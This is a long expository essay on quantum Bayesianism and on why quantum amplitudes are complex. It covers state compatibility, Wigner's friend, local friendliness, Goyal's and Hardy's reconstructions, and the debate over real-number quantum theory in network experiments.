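In the quantum version, the agent assigns a joint density operator to N systems from the source. Because swapping systems leaves it unchanged and she could extend it to any larger number of systems, it is a weighted average of states in which every system independently has the same density operator ρ. The weights are again unique. To prove this, Caves and colleagues imagine making the same reference measurement on every system. The results are exchangeable, so de Finetti's theorem applies to them, and their probabilities determine the joint state.

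Requiring that the state be extendable also rules out entanglement here. For example, three qubits in an equal superposition of (up, up, up) and (down, down, down) are in a symmetric state. But because that state is pure, any fourth qubit would be uncorrelated with the three, so swapping it with one of them would change the overall state.

Alice and Bob illustrate how two agents come to agree. Both judge a source exchangeable, and to keep the arithmetic short, they consider only two candidates for ρ. One is ψ, which gives X plus with probability 0.933. The other is the diagonal matrix with entries 0.75 and 0.25, which gives X plus with probability 0.5. Alice starts with a weight of 0.9 on ψ, and Bob with 0.1.

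The agents measure X on ten qubits and get nine plus results and one minus. That sequence has probability 0.933⁹ × 0.067 ≈ 0.0359 under ψ and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 under the other candidate. By Bayes' rule, each agent multiplies their odds on ψ by the ratio of these probabilities, about 37. Ten more qubits with the same tally multiply the odds by 37 again.

| X results so far | Alice's weight on ψ | Alice's price for plus next | Bob's weight on ψ | Bob's price for plus next |
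|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.100 | 0.543 |
| 9 plus, 1 minus | 0.997 | 0.932 | 0.803 | 0.848 |
| 18 plus, 2 minus | 0.9999 | 0.933 | 0.993 | 0.930 |

At every stage, Alice and Bob each have a definite state for the next qubit, the weighted average of the two candidates, so neither needs to mention an unknown state. In practice, an agent spreads her weights over all density operators. Caves and colleagues state that the agents' states still converge if the measurements are informative enough and neither agent has given zero weight to the region the data favour. Alice and Bob must also agree on what the detector measures, and both must judge the source exchangeable, which is a bad judgement if the source drifts during the day.

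This account explains why physicists agree and why they talk as if they had found something. Timpson's *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* describes it as a subjective "surrogate" for objectivity. But it does not explain why about nine in ten qubits give plus. Someone who thinks the source has a real state can cite that state as the reason.

The quantum de Finetti theorem fails if amplitudes must be real numbers. Consider an equal mixture of "every qubit is positive along Y" and "every qubit is negative along Y". The imaginary entries cancel, so a theory with only real amplitudes allows this joint state. The state is exchangeable, but writing it as a mixture of products of identical states requires the two Y states, which the real theory lacks. An agent in such a world could judge a source exchangeable and still be unable to treat it as having an unknown state. Whether experiments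 exclude real amplitudes is a separate dispute.

Caves and colleagues reject the compromise that pure states are facts and only the weights are beliefs. They use the matrix with 0.75 and 0.25 on its diagonal, which is a mixture of up and down with weights 3/4 and 1/4, and also an equal mixture of ψ and its mirror image. If the qubit is really up or down, the chance of Z up is already 1 or 0, and 0.75 expresses ignorance. If it is really in ψ or its mirror image, 0.75 is the objective chance. The argument is weaker when somebody tossed a coin to choose between up and down, because the first reading then gives the true history, even though no measurement can confirm it. It works better for one qubit of an entangled pair, where nobody tossed a coin.

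### How far two states may differ

Alice and Bob converged because they saw the same data. But two people often know different things about the same system, which raises the question of how much their states may differ. In 1991, Rudolf Peierls proposed that their density operators should commute and have a nonzero product.

Brun explains in *How much state assignments can differ* that the first of these conditions is too strict. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a qubit is prepared as up or as plus. Alice saw that the coin selected up, so she assigns up. Bob did not see the coin, so he assigns the average of the two states. Their matrices do not commute, but neither Alice nor Bob has made a mistake.

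Todd Brun, Jerry Finkelstein and David Mermin replaced Peierls's conditions with the single criterion that two states are compatible exactly when their supports share at least one line. The *support* of a density operator is the space spanned by its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. Brun reasons that if both agents' information is reliable, an outcome that either considers impossible must stay impossible when they combine what they know, so the support of the combined state must lie within both agents' supports. Under this criterion, two different pure states are never compatible.

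For commuting states, the criterion reduces to common sense. *Conditions for compatibility of quantum state assignments* gives an example in which one person sees 4 on the north face of a die and another sees 1 on the east face. The first observation rules out 3 and 4 for the top face and the second rules out 1 and 6, so the two people can agree that the top face is 2 or 5. If a third person claims to see 5 on the south face, that rules out 2 and 5 as well, so at least one of the three has to give up a belief.

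In *A Bayesian approach to compatibility, improvement, and pooling of quantum states*, Leifer and Spekkens (2011) derive the compatibility criterion from their quantum Bayes' rule, once for each of the two main schools of Bayesians. Objective Bayesians hold that the available data fix one correct prior. For them, two states are compatible if they could result from updating one shared prior on two different pieces of data. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior, so they cannot rely on a shared one. They can instead call two states compatible if some measurement, which both agents describe in the same way, has a possible result that would bring them to the same state.

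The subjective version has a short proof. If the two supports share a line χ, the agents can test for χ, and a positive result leads both to assign χ. If the supports share no line, no result can bring the agents to agree, because conditioning never moves an agent's state outside its original support.

Caves, Fuchs and Schack put less weight on the criterion. They see nothing irrational in two people assigning different pure states, and they list weaker conditions under which a disagreement might count as resolvable. Suppose Wanda assigns up and Theo assigns down, then somebody measures X and gets plus, and both now assign plus. Under the weakest of these conditions, their original states were compatible. Leifer and Spekkens compare this to a coin that Wanda believes has landed heads and Theo believes has landed tails. If someone tosses it again in front of them, they will agree about the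 second toss and still disagree about the first. The comparison is fair because the X measurement, like the second toss, replaced what they had disagreed about.

### Pooling

Suppose a fair coin decides whether to prepare a qubit as up or as down. Wanda and Theo each get a hint that is right four times in five, and both hints favour up, so each assigns up a probability of 0.8. If the hints were independent, the combined odds are 0.8 × 0.8 to 0.2 × 0.2, which gives up a probability of 0.941. If Wanda and Theo read the same hint, the probability is still 0.8. Their states are identical in the two cases, so no formula that combines only their states can be right in both.

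Leifer and Spekkens therefore treat another person's state as a piece of data. An agent who learns it should condition on it, using her opinion of how that person came to hold it. Herbut calls this revision "improvement" in *On Compatibility and Improvement of Different Quantum State Assignments*. Members of a group that has to act together imagine a neutral decision-maker who conditions on all their states. If they share a prior and their evidence is close to independent, the result is a pooling rule that Spekkens and Howard Wiseman had proposed earlier. Leifer and Spekkens admit that people may not be able to adopt the neutral position. This limits the approach for subjective Bayesians, since nothing obliges the members to agree on the neutral decision-maker's prior.

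### When the probability is 1

An agent who assigns a qubit the state "up" is certain that a Z measurement will give the result "up". Roger Penrose argued that such certainty shows that quantum states are real. For every pure state, there is a yes-or-no measurement that only a system in that state is certain to pass, so he concluded that something in the world must guarantee the answer.

Caves, Fuchs and Schack (2007), in *Subjective probability and quantum certainty*, reply that a probability of 1 is a belief like any other. Part of their case concerns the devices that prepare states. Such a device might contain its own qubit, which it flips if the incoming qubit is down. It then flips the incoming qubit if its own is now down. Whatever its state on arrival, the incoming qubit leaves in the state the device's qubit started in. Two agents who agree on how the device works, but are certain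 of opposite starting states for its qubit, will therefore be certain of opposite results.

This shows that a description of the wiring alone does not determine the state. A realist can still say that the device's qubit had a real state too, and that one of the agents was wrong about it.

Their argument from locality is harder to answer:

1. Two distant three-level particles share a maximally entangled state. Alice can measure hers in any one of 40 contexts, which Asher Peres's proof of the Kochen–Specker theorem supplies.
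2. Whichever context she picks, her result makes one outcome of the matching measurement on Bob's particle certain and the other two impossible.
3. Suppose certainty always reflects a property that is already there. By locality, this property cannot depend on what Alice chose to measure.
4. Bob's particle must then have definite values for all 40 contexts at once, which the Kochen–Specker theorem forbids.

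So anyone who infers a pre-existing property from certainty has to give up locality. Caves and colleagues mention one other option, the many-worlds interpretation.

Critics of Caves and colleagues argue that if a scientist measures Z on one qubit after another and always gets "up", as she expected, the results need an explanation. Caves and colleagues answer that she isn't surprised, and that a hidden instruction to give "up" would add nothing to her certainty. They are right that she isn't surprised, but she might be certain of a result and still want to know why it happens.

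Timpson presses this point in *Quantum Bayesianism* (2008). He finds a workable picture of the world for the view, in which physical systems have powers to produce events when they interact, but no earlier fact fixes those events or even gives them a probability. He concludes that explanation remains a difficulty. He also adapts the philosopher G. E. Moore's puzzle about how odd it is to say "it is raining, but I don't believe it". The quantum Bayesian seems to have to say "I am certain the result will be up, but it is not certain that it will be". Caves and colleagues had already cited a distinction that removes the contradiction. A gambler can feel certain that red will come up without thinking that the wheel guarantees it. Holding both attitudes after careful reflection is still strange, since most people would take the lack of a guarantee as a reason to be less sure.

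The philosopher John Earman has raised a different objection, based on the Lüders rule. When a filter passes a qubit as up, the rule gives the same final state for every prior that allows this result. Everyone who accepts the rule must then offer the same odds, and this shared value looks very much like an objective chance. The quantum Bayesian can answer that these agents must first agree about what the filter does, as the example of the two flips shows.

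*Is the Reality Criterion Analytic?* (2019) replies to both objections. On the subjective view, a single probability is neither correct nor incorrect, so nothing has to make it correct. Even someone who thinks certainty can be justified need not suppose that what justifies it is present in the system now. Stacey reports in *Ideas Abandoned en Route to QBism* (2019) that the 2007 paper was the last its three authors wrote together, and that Caves, one of the founders of the view, does not subscribe to QBism.

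### The theorem of Pusey, Barrett and Rudolph

Other defenders of the belief view think a quantum state expresses partial knowledge of some underlying physical condition. If so, preparing up and preparing plus could sometimes produce the same condition. Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph ruled this out in a theorem that Del Santo and Gisin review.

Two separate sources each prepare a qubit in the state up or plus, and a third party measures the two qubits jointly. The measurement has four outcomes, and each of the four possible preparations makes a different outcome impossible. Suppose each source produces, with probability at least q, a physical condition compatible with both states. Then, with probability at least q², the pair's condition is compatible with all four preparations. The device must still give an outcome, but every outcome is impossible for one of the four preparations.

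The proof assumes that the two sources produce their conditions independently, though some models drop this assumption. It also assumes that an underlying condition determines the probabilities of the outcomes. QBists deny this, so the theorem does not rule out their view. It does rule out the more moderate position that quantum states are beliefs about ordinary hidden facts, unless its defenders give up independence.

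### Wigner's friend

In a thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner, a friend in a sealed laboratory receives a qubit in the state plus, measures Z and sees up. She now assigns the qubit the state up. Wigner, who is outside, treats the laboratory as one large quantum system and assigns it an equal superposition of "up, and she saw up" and "down, and she saw down".

These states lead to different bets. In principle, Wigner could reverse everything that happened in the laboratory, recover the qubit and measure X. He is certain of plus, but if the friend applies the Lüders rule to her own result, she prices plus at $0.50. Their disagreement goes beyond Wigner's ignorance of what she saw. As David Deutsch pointed out, she can pass out a note that reads "I have seen one definite result" without destroying the superposition, provided the note does not reveal which result. They have assigned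 different pure states to the laboratory, and these are incompatible under the criterion of Brun, Finkelstein and Mermin.

Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner turned this tension into a theorem. According to Del Santo and Gisin, it shows that three assumptions lead to a contradiction: an agent may be certain of whatever quantum theory gives a probability of 1, even when the system includes other agents; agents can adopt one another's conclusions; and every measurement has a single result. A QBist can reject the second assumption, because the friend's certainty is the friend's own belief.

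The *local friendliness theorem*, which Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues published in 2020, does not depend on what anybody is certain of. Two friends, Charlie and Debbie, each measure one qubit of an entangled pair in a sealed laboratory. Alice stands outside Charlie's laboratory and Bob outside Debbie's, far away. Each has three options. The first is to open the door and read the friend's record. The other two are to reverse the friend's measurement and then make a different measurement on the recovered qubit. The theorem has three assumptions:

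- *Absoluteness of observed events*: a result that somebody observes is a single fact for everyone.
- *No superdeterminism*: the friends' results are statistically independent of the options that Alice and Bob choose later.
- *Locality of observed events*: Alice's choice makes no difference to the probability of what Bob observes, even given the friends' results, and vice versa.

If all three assumptions hold, what Charlie and Debbie saw determines what Alice and Bob will read if they open the doors. For any given pair of results the friends saw, Alice and Bob's results for the other options may be correlated in any way that does not let one person's choice affect the other's probabilities. Even with the strongest such correlations, which reach S = 4 in the CHSH test, a certain weighted sum of averages cannot exceed 6. The same limit holds on average over whatever the friends see, but quantum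 theory predicts a value of up to 7.345.

Bell's theorem also requires hidden variables that screen off each side's results from the other's. This theorem requires only that observed results be facts, so a violation excludes more theories. No one has performed a convincing test, because the existing experiments use single particles, such as photons, as the "friends", and few people would count these as observers. One proposal is to use a human-level artificial intelligence running on a reversible quantum computer, but Del Santo and Gisin regard this idea as science fiction for the foreseeable future.

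Anyone who expects a full experiment to exceed 6 has to reject one of the three assumptions, and the main interpretations differ over which.

| Position | What it gives up | Its account of the friend's result |
|---|---|---|
| QBism | Absoluteness | An event for the friend, and for Wigner only once he learns of it |
| Everett | Absoluteness | Each result occurs, in its own branch |
| Bohm's theory | Locality | One result for everyone, with instant influences between distant systems |
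| Superdeterminism | Independence of choices and results | One result for everyone, correlated with later choices |
| Physical collapse | The quantum prediction itself | One result for everyone, which nobody can reverse |

The theorem does not support any of these positions over the others, but it shows what QBists have to give up. In 2007 Caves and colleagues sharply distinguished probabilities, which belong to an agent, from measurement results, which they called objective because results do not depend on anyone's beliefs. De Finetti's account of agreement relies on the same distinction, since Alice and Bob converge by updating on one shared list of results. If results are also personal, Alice and Bob have separate lists, and Alice learns Bob's by asking him. In an ordinary laboratory this makes no practical difference, because nobody can reverse the measurements and the two lists match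 whenever people compare them. But a QBist has to treat that match as another of Alice's expectations, and cannot explain it by saying that both saw the same event.

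## Why complex amplitudes, and not some other extension of probability?

Most of the calculations so far would work without complex numbers. The state ψ and the outcomes of Z and X have real amplitudes, and Alice and Bob need nothing more to reach the CHSH limit of 2√2. Imaginary numbers become necessary only with the third axis, Y, whose outcomes have the vectors (1, i)/√2 and (1, −i)/√2. In a world without that axis, every state and every measurement operator could be a matrix of real numbers. Physicists call the two-level system in such a world a *rebit*. An agent there could use the Born rule and the Lüders rule unchanged, and no bookie could exploit her, so something other than coherence has to explain why the amplitudes in our world are complex.

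### Cox's method with fewer assumptions

Youssef dropped Cox's requirement that plausibilities be real numbers. Logic still requires the product of plausibilities to be associative, because grouping does not matter in "b and c and d". But the product need not be commutative, even though "b and c" is the same proposition as "c and b". One order multiplies the plausibility of b given a by that of c given a and b, while the other multiplies the plausibility of c given a by that of b given a and c.

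Even quaternions therefore qualify, although the order in which their three imaginary units i, j and k are multiplied matters (ij = k but ji = −k). The restriction comes when Youssef wants to predict frequencies, because he then needs the squared size of a product to equal the product of the squared sizes. Only the real numbers, the complex numbers and the quaternions have such a size. He does not choose among them, and gets ordinary quantum theory from complex numbers and Dirac's theory of the electron from quaternions.

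Goyal, Knuth and Skilling (2009), in *Origin of Complex Quantum Amplitudes and Feynman's Rules*, try to single out the complex numbers. They describe an experiment by the sequence of its results, such as [plus, up, plus] for a qubit that gives plus, then up, then plus. Sequences combine in two ways:

- In series, [plus, up] followed by [up, plus] gives [plus, up, plus].
- In parallel, [plus, up, plus] and [plus, down, plus] give [plus, (up or down), plus]. Here a single detector covers both middle results and does not distinguish between them.

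Their main premise is the *pair postulate*: two real numbers represent each sequence, and the sequence's probability depends continuously on both of them. They do not assume any arithmetic for the pairs. The arithmetic has to come from the way sequences combine:

1. The order and grouping of parallel combinations make no difference. After a suitable relabelling of the pairs, parallel combination is therefore ordinary addition, component by component.
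2. Series combination distributes over parallel combination, so it is a kind of multiplication, with eight unknown coefficients.
3. The grouping of series combinations makes no difference either, which leaves five possible products.
4. A result that nobody could refine further makes earlier results irrelevant to later ones. The probability of two sequences in series is therefore the product of their probabilities, which nearly fixes the probability formula for each product.

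| Product of (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) | Probability of (a₁, a₂) | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| (a₁b₁ − a₂b₂, a₁b₂ + a₂b₁) | a power of a₁² + a₂² | Survives |
| (a₁b₁, a₁b₂ + a₂b₁) | a power of a₁ times an exponential of a₂/a₁ | Fails when one reverses a sequence |
| (a₁b₁, a₂b₂) | a power of a₁ times a power of a₂ | Fails the repetition test, unless one power is zero |
| (a₁b₁, a₁b₂) | a power of a₁ | Ignores the second number |
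| (a₁b₁, a₂b₁) | a power of a₁ | Ignores the second number |

The surviving product is complex multiplication. Amplitudes add for alternatives that no detector distinguishes and multiply for successive steps, as Feynman's rules require.

The repetition test also determines the power to which an amplitude's size must be raised to give a probability. Suppose someone measures X and gets plus, passes the qubit through the detector that covers both up and down, and immediately measures X again. The middle detector doesn't distinguish up from down, so the second result must also be plus. Under the Born rule, the routes through up and down each contribute an amplitude of 1/2. These add up to 1, which gives a probability of 1 when squared. Under a fourth-power rule, an outcome with probability 1/2 would have an amplitude whose squared size is 0.707. Each route would then contribute 0.707, for a total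 of 1.414, and the probability of a second plus would be 1.414⁴, or 4, which is impossible.

### Which premise carries the result

The third row of the table shows how much depends on the pair postulate. If the probability is a₁², the product in that row passes the repetition test and every other test. The result is quantum theory with real amplitudes, plus a second number that has no effect on the probability. Goyal and colleagues reject it only because they require the probability to depend on both numbers. The pair postulate also excludes quaternions from the start, since they need four numbers.

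They defend the postulate as a minimal form of Niels Bohr's principle of complementarity, by which no single experiment reveals everything about a system. Complementarity explains why a description should contain more than any single experiment can reveal, but not why it should contain exactly twice as much.

In *Operational reconstruction of Feynman rules for quantum amplitudes via composition algebras*, Köplinger, Habeck and Goyal (2025) drop the postulate but keep the symmetries. They add some assumptions of their own, chiefly that a sequence that reads the same backwards has a real amplitude. The real numbers, the complex numbers, the quaternions and the "split" forms of the last two all remain possible. A split-complex number has a unit whose square is +1 instead of −1. If its components are a₁ and a₂, its "probability" is a₁² − a₂², which can be zero or negative. Köplinger and colleagues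 allow the split forms on the condition that no amplitude with a zero or negative "probability" represents a possible sequence.

The probability is quadratic in the amplitude in every surviving case, so this kind of argument explains the square in the Born rule well but the complex numbers poorly. *The relativistic reason for quantum probability amplitudes* (2025) instead derives complex amplitudes from the requirement that probability distributions respect relativity.

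Since their derivation never refers to more than one system, Goyal and his co-authors conclude that features such as non-locality and the ban on signalling are secondary to the structure of quantum theory. The alternatives they reject suggest otherwise, because real, complex and quaternionic amplitudes differ most clearly when systems combine.

### Counting parameters

Generalised probabilistic theories let us compare possible extensions of probability without mentioning amplitudes. Such a theory describes a system's state by a list of probabilities for a few chosen experiments, enough to determine the probabilities for all the others. Tossing a coin to choose between two preparations averages their lists, so the set of allowed lists is convex.

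Among two-level systems, a classical bit's set of states is a line segment, a rebit's is a disc and a qubit's is a ball. In another theory, the probabilities for Z up and X plus can independently take any value from 0 to 1, so the set is a square. The agent who priced Z up at $0.75 and X plus at $0.99 would be describing a valid state of that system. Pairs of such systems can reach S = 4 in the CHSH test.

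In 2001 Lucien Hardy used this framework to derive quantum theory for finite systems, which Köplinger and colleagues count among the first successful derivations. Let N be the number of states that one measurement can distinguish, and K the number of probabilities needed to fix an unnormalised state. Hardy assumed that both numbers multiply when two systems combine, which makes K a power of N. Classical probability has K = N, and quantum theory has K = N². He ruled out the classical case by requiring a continuous, reversible path between any two pure states. A coin has no such path, because every state between heads and tails is a mixture. He also assumed that K is as small as the other axioms allow, which gives K = N².

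Real and quaternionic theories violate the assumption that K multiplies. K counts the real numbers needed to specify a density operator. For d levels, the operator has d real numbers on its diagonal and d(d − 1)/2 independent entries off it. Each off-diagonal entry takes one real number in the real theory, two in the complex theory and four in the quaternionic one.

| Amplitudes | One two-level system | Two systems, by multiplying | Two systems, by counting |
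|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Complex | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Quaternionic | 6 | 36 | 28 |

The match in the complex row reflects *local tomography*, which means that two people in different laboratories can determine any joint state by measuring their own systems and comparing results. In the quaternionic theory, the joint matrix is too small to represent even the states that two laboratories could prepare separately. In the real theory, the joint state contains one number that local measurements cannot determine.

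That tenth number belongs to the product Y₁Y₂. Y is an imaginary matrix, but Y₁Y₂ is real because the two factors of i multiply to −1. Consider two states of a pair of rebits:

(1 + Y₁Y₂)/4 and (1 − Y₁Y₂)/4.

An observer with one rebit can measure only real operators. The trace of Y times a real symmetric matrix is zero, so the Y₁Y₂ term drops out of every local prediction, and local measurements on either state behave like tosses of two independent fair coins. Yet a joint measurement of Y₁Y₂ distinguishes the states with certainty. With complex amplitudes, the first state is an equal mixture of "both positive along Y" and "both negative along Y", which is the kind of state that made the quantum de Finetti theorem fail for real amplitudes.

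Howard Barnum and Alexander Wilce considered theories in which the states of each system form a highly symmetric set, a class that includes the real, complex and quaternionic theories. They showed that if such a theory is locally tomographic and at least one of its systems is a qubit, then it is complex quantum theory (with classical information allowed as well).

Local tomography is attractive because without it, two laboratories could never learn everything about a joint system by combining the results of their separate measurements. But rationality does not require it. An agent in the real-amplitude theory must hold an opinion about Y₁Y₂ that she cannot derive from her opinions about separate measurements, and doing so does not expose her to a sure loss.

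### What Bayesian consistency fixes

A different approach starts from the agent. In *General Bayesian Theories and the Emergence of the Exclusivity Principle*, Chiribella, Cabello and colleagues (2019) give her a basic family of experiments with one ordinary sample space, together with actions she can take beforehand. Measuring X on a qubit, for example, amounts to rotating it and then measuring Z. Her belief can contain more than her probabilities for the basic experiments, just as a density operator contains more than its diagonal. When she learns a result, she revises her belief under three axioms:

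- After she learns a result E, her new probabilities come from her old ones by ordinary conditionalisation.
- If she was already certain of E, learning E changes nothing.
- Suppose a later result F makes her certain that an earlier result was E, and the earlier experiment did not alter the probability of F. Then, once she learns F, she believes what she would have believed if nobody had performed the earlier experiment.

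The second axiom rules out von Neumann's version of the update rule, which would make her odds on the remaining levels equal even though she learned nothing new from the result.

Chiribella and colleagues then define an *ideal experiment* as one after which the agent can still gather finer information, with the same probabilities as before. In quantum theory, the ideal experiments are exactly the sharp measurements. Chiribella and colleagues prove that in every theory satisfying the axioms, ideal experiments obey the *exclusivity principle*: if every pair of outcomes in a set are alternatives in some ideal experiment, the probabilities of all the outcomes in the set add up to at most 1.

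An example shows how an agent can break the principle that the probabilities of outcomes add up to at most 1 when any two of them are mutually exclusive. Three experiments have the outcomes {a, d, f}, {d, b, e} and {a, b, c}. The agent gives a probability 1/2, b and d 3/8 each, c and f 1/8 each, and e 1/4. The probabilities in each experiment add up to 1, so a bookie who runs only one of them cannot exploit her. But any two of a, b and d are mutually exclusive, and the probabilities of the three add up to 5/4. If her theory satisfied the axioms, the method used in the proof would turn a, b and d into outcomes of one sequence of yes-or-no tests, where at most one of them can occur. A bookie could then run that sequence, sell her $1 tickets on the three outcomes for a total of $1.25 and pay out at most $1.

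This argument comes closer than most to extending Dutch book reasoning to measurements that cannot be performed together. But it treats outcomes as the same if their probabilities always agree, a definition Pitowsky avoided, and so it assumes noncontextuality.

Cabello had shown earlier that the principle becomes stronger when it is applied to independent experiments together. For a spin-1 particle, five axes can be arranged in a ring so that neighbours are perpendicular. Neighbouring axes cannot both give the result zero, so if each axis gives zero with the same probability p, the principle allows p to be as high as 1/2. Suppose a second, independent particle has the same arrangement, with the axes numbered from 0 to 4. There are then five joint results of the form "zero on axis n for the first particle and on axis 2n for the second", counting round the ring. Any two of these exclude each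 other. If their values of n are neighbours, the first particle's results are incompatible, and otherwise the second particle's are. Each joint result has probability p², so the principle requires 5p² to be at most 1, which limits p to 1/√5, or about 0.447. This is the quantum maximum. Pre-existing noncontextual values would limit p to 0.4.

With this assumption about parallel experiments, Chiribella and colleagues derive the quantum limit on correlations for every Bell test and every Kochen–Specker test. They conclude that the Born rule follows from Bayesian consistency and is therefore more than an "empirical addition", as Fuchs and Schack called it.

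The conclusion goes too far. The result sets an upper limit on correlations, and a classical agent, whose S never exceeds 2, also stays within it. The result also relies on being able to run any two independent experiments in parallel, which is a fact about laboratories and not a norm of belief. The limit also doesn't settle which amplitudes to use, because quantum theory with real amplitudes satisfies the same three axioms and reaches the same Bell correlations. Chiribella and his co-authors leave open whether Bayesian conditions alone could yield the whole quantum formalism.

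### A network with two sources

Real quantum theory can match every prediction for a single system and for any Bell test with one source. In 2021, Marc-Olivier Renou and colleagues found an experiment whose predicted results it apparently cannot match. One source sends a pair of qubits to Alice and Bob, and an independent source sends another pair to Bob and Charlie. Bob measures his two qubits jointly, which entangles Alice's qubit with Charlie's although the two have never interacted. Renou's team combined the results into a score that can reach 6√2, about 8.49, in complex quantum theory but cannot exceed 7.66 in the real theory. Experiments reported in 2022 agreed with the complex theory, and one with superconducting qubits exceeded the real limit by 43 standard deviations.

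The way the real theory imitates the complex one helps explain why two sources matter. A method that Ernst Stueckelberg studied in 1960 attaches a two-level *flag* to the system. Level 0 marks the real part of each amplitude, and level 1 marks the imaginary part. The qubit state (up + i down)/√2 becomes ((up, 0) + (down, 1))/√2. Multiplying by i becomes a quarter turn of the flag, given by the matrix J with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which satisfies J² = −I just as i² = −1.

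Two qubits have two flags, so the same complex state can correspond to different real vectors. For example, (i up) together with (−i down) is the same complex state as up together with down, because i × (−i) = 1. With flags, the first description has both flags at 1 and a minus sign, while the second has both flags at 0. Turning Alice's flag should have the same effect as turning Bob's, and it does if the flags share the state (1 + Y₁Y₂)/4. In effect, the same square root of −1 then serves as i for both qubits.

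A single source can send out flags that agree in this way. Two independent sources cannot make their flags agree, if independence means that their joint state is a product of two separate states. With this encoding, the sources would use opposite signs for i half the time, and Bob's joint measurement would mix those cases with the ones where the signs match.

### Four ways to keep the numbers real

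Renou and colleagues assumed real matrices, the usual positivity of states, the standard Kronecker product for combining systems (which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other), and sources in a product state. Their opponents keep the real matrices and change one of the other assumptions.

In *Quantum theory based on real numbers cannot be experimentally falsified*, Hoffreumon and Woods (2026) change only the meaning of independence. They argue that an experimenter can check that local measurements on two sources show no correlation, but not that the joint state is a product. The two conditions are equivalent in complex quantum theory but not in the real theory, where the state (1 + Y₁Y₂)/4 shows no correlation under local measurements even though it is not a product. If sources may share correlations that local measurements cannot detect, the real theory reproduces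 every quantum prediction for any finite network. Hoffreumon and Woods extend the result to experiments with many rounds of operations and measurements, in which each party's operations stay local throughout.

This approach requires hidden correlations everywhere, since flags from any two sources, however distant, would have to agree. Hoffreumon and Woods suggest that such correlations might date from the universe's common early history. Del Santo and Gisin note that the independence of the sources plays the same role in network experiments as the free choice of settings does in a Bell test, so giving it up may sound like superdeterminism. The comparison is a little unfair, because this approach needs only one fixed correlation and leaves the choice of settings free.

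In their 2025 paper *Quantum mechanics based on real numbers*, Barrios Hita, Trushechkin and colleagues replace the product rule for combining systems with a physical requirement that an operation on one system must act trivially on every other. They then treat each troublesome pair of vectors as one state. This reduces the 16 real amplitudes of two flagged qubits to 8, the number of real parameters in four complex amplitudes. Nobody can observe the difference between the vectors in a pair, because the flag cannot be measured on its own.

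An earlier paper by Hoffreumon and Woods, *The Locality of Quantum Theory Does Not Require Complex Numbers*, contains two further constructions. Both allow only real matrices that encode complex ones, so a qubit again has four parameters and a pair has 16, which restores local tomography. One construction combines systems by a new rule that copies complex multiplication, with J in place of i. The other keeps the Kronecker product but drops positivity, so some entangled states have negative eigenvalues. The Born rule still gives ordinary probabilities because the theory restricts the measurement operators to match. Awkwardly, without positivity, the set of allowed states depends on how one divides the whole into subsystems.

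| Theory | How systems combine | What independent sources means | Allowed states | Matches the network test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renou's real theory | Kronecker product | Product state | All positive real matrices | No |
| Hoffreumon and Woods, shared correlations | Kronecker product | No correlation in local results | All positive real matrices | Yes |
| Barrios Hita and colleagues | Kronecker product, with equivalent vectors merged | Product state, up to equivalence | Flagged states only | Yes |
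| Hoffreumon and Woods, new product | Copy of the complex rule | Product under the new rule | Positive matrices that encode complex ones | Yes |
| Hoffreumon and Woods, no positivity | Kronecker product | Product state | Matrices that encode complex ones, some not positive | Yes |

### Hidden influences or hidden complex numbers

Feng, Ren and Vedral (2025), in *Locality implies Complex Numbers in Quantum Mechanics*, object to the new combination rules because combining two flagged systems requires merging their flags into one. The merged flag is 0 if the two flags are equal and 1 if they differ, with a minus sign if both are 1. The systems may be far apart, so Feng and colleagues call this joint operation a hidden nonlocal map. It has no effect if the systems never meet, but it matters once somebody performs an entangling operation on parts of both, as Bob does in the network.

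Hoffreumon and Woods reply that the disagreement is about words, since Feng and colleagues define locality by the Kronecker product. The objection is strong only if the flags are physical objects that travel with the particles. If they are notation, merging them is a step in a calculation and sends nothing between distant systems.

However, in *The Requirement of (at least) Complex Structure for Quantum Mechanics*, Vaughan (2026) calls theories that treat the flags as notation only "nominally real". A two-by-two real matrix encodes a complex number exactly when it commutes with J. The new theories allow only operators that meet this condition, so they still use complex arithmetic, with each number written as a two-by-two real matrix. Vaughan adds that Stueckelberg meant his lectures to explain to students why quantum theory needs i.

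Vaughan also offers a physical reason for the structure. A real state vector must keep its length as it changes, so an antisymmetric matrix must generate the change. If energy is conserved in every state, that matrix must commute with the energy operator. For a rebit, the only antisymmetric matrices are multiples of J, and the only symmetric matrices that commute with J are multiples of the identity, so a rebit that changes over time has the same energy in every state. For a system to have several energies and evolve in each, every energy level must appear at least twice, and the generator then acts on each pair of levels as J does. Quaternions also meet this requirement, with four copies of each level. The argument gives a good reason to expect at least complex numbers in a world with time and conserved energy, but it relies on a physical law rather than a rule for betting.

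Vaughan is right about the theories that restrict their operators. They only rewrite i as a matrix and leave the structure of complex quantum theory intact. The theory with shared correlations is a more serious rival because it allows states that have no complex counterpart. Hoffreumon and Woods say that finding two pairs of independent systems that a joint measurement can tell apart but local measurements cannot would reveal these states. Such an observation would refute the complex theory. Nobody has made one yet, so both theories fit the data. Hoffreumon and Woods warn that cryptographic schemes secure under the complex theory might be open to attack through the extra correlations.

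A Bayesian can compare the two theories by asking what she would expect to see under each. If she thinks the extra states of the real theory should turn up occasionally, every search that fails to find them lowers her probability for that theory. If she instead thinks every flag in the universe has shared one orientation since the beginning, no search will change her mind, because her version of the real theory makes the same predictions as the complex one.

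## What would it change for reasoning under uncertainty outside physics?

Some psychologists and decision theorists use quantum probability to model opinion polls, gambles and everyday guesses. Their work raises the questions of whether people's judgements actually follow quantum formulas and whether an ideal reasoner should ever depart from classical probability on such matters. Even if people's judgements do follow quantum formulas, that would not imply that an ideal reasoner should use them, because people often judge badly and a formula can describe bad judgement accurately.

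### The ideal reasoner

Suppose a doctor wonders whether a patient smokes, has asthma and will recover within a month. She can learn all three answers, so the questions belong to one context, where the Born rule adds nothing to the classical axioms. If she used interference terms to relate the questions, a bookie could make a Dutch book against her, because one set of facts would still settle all her bets.

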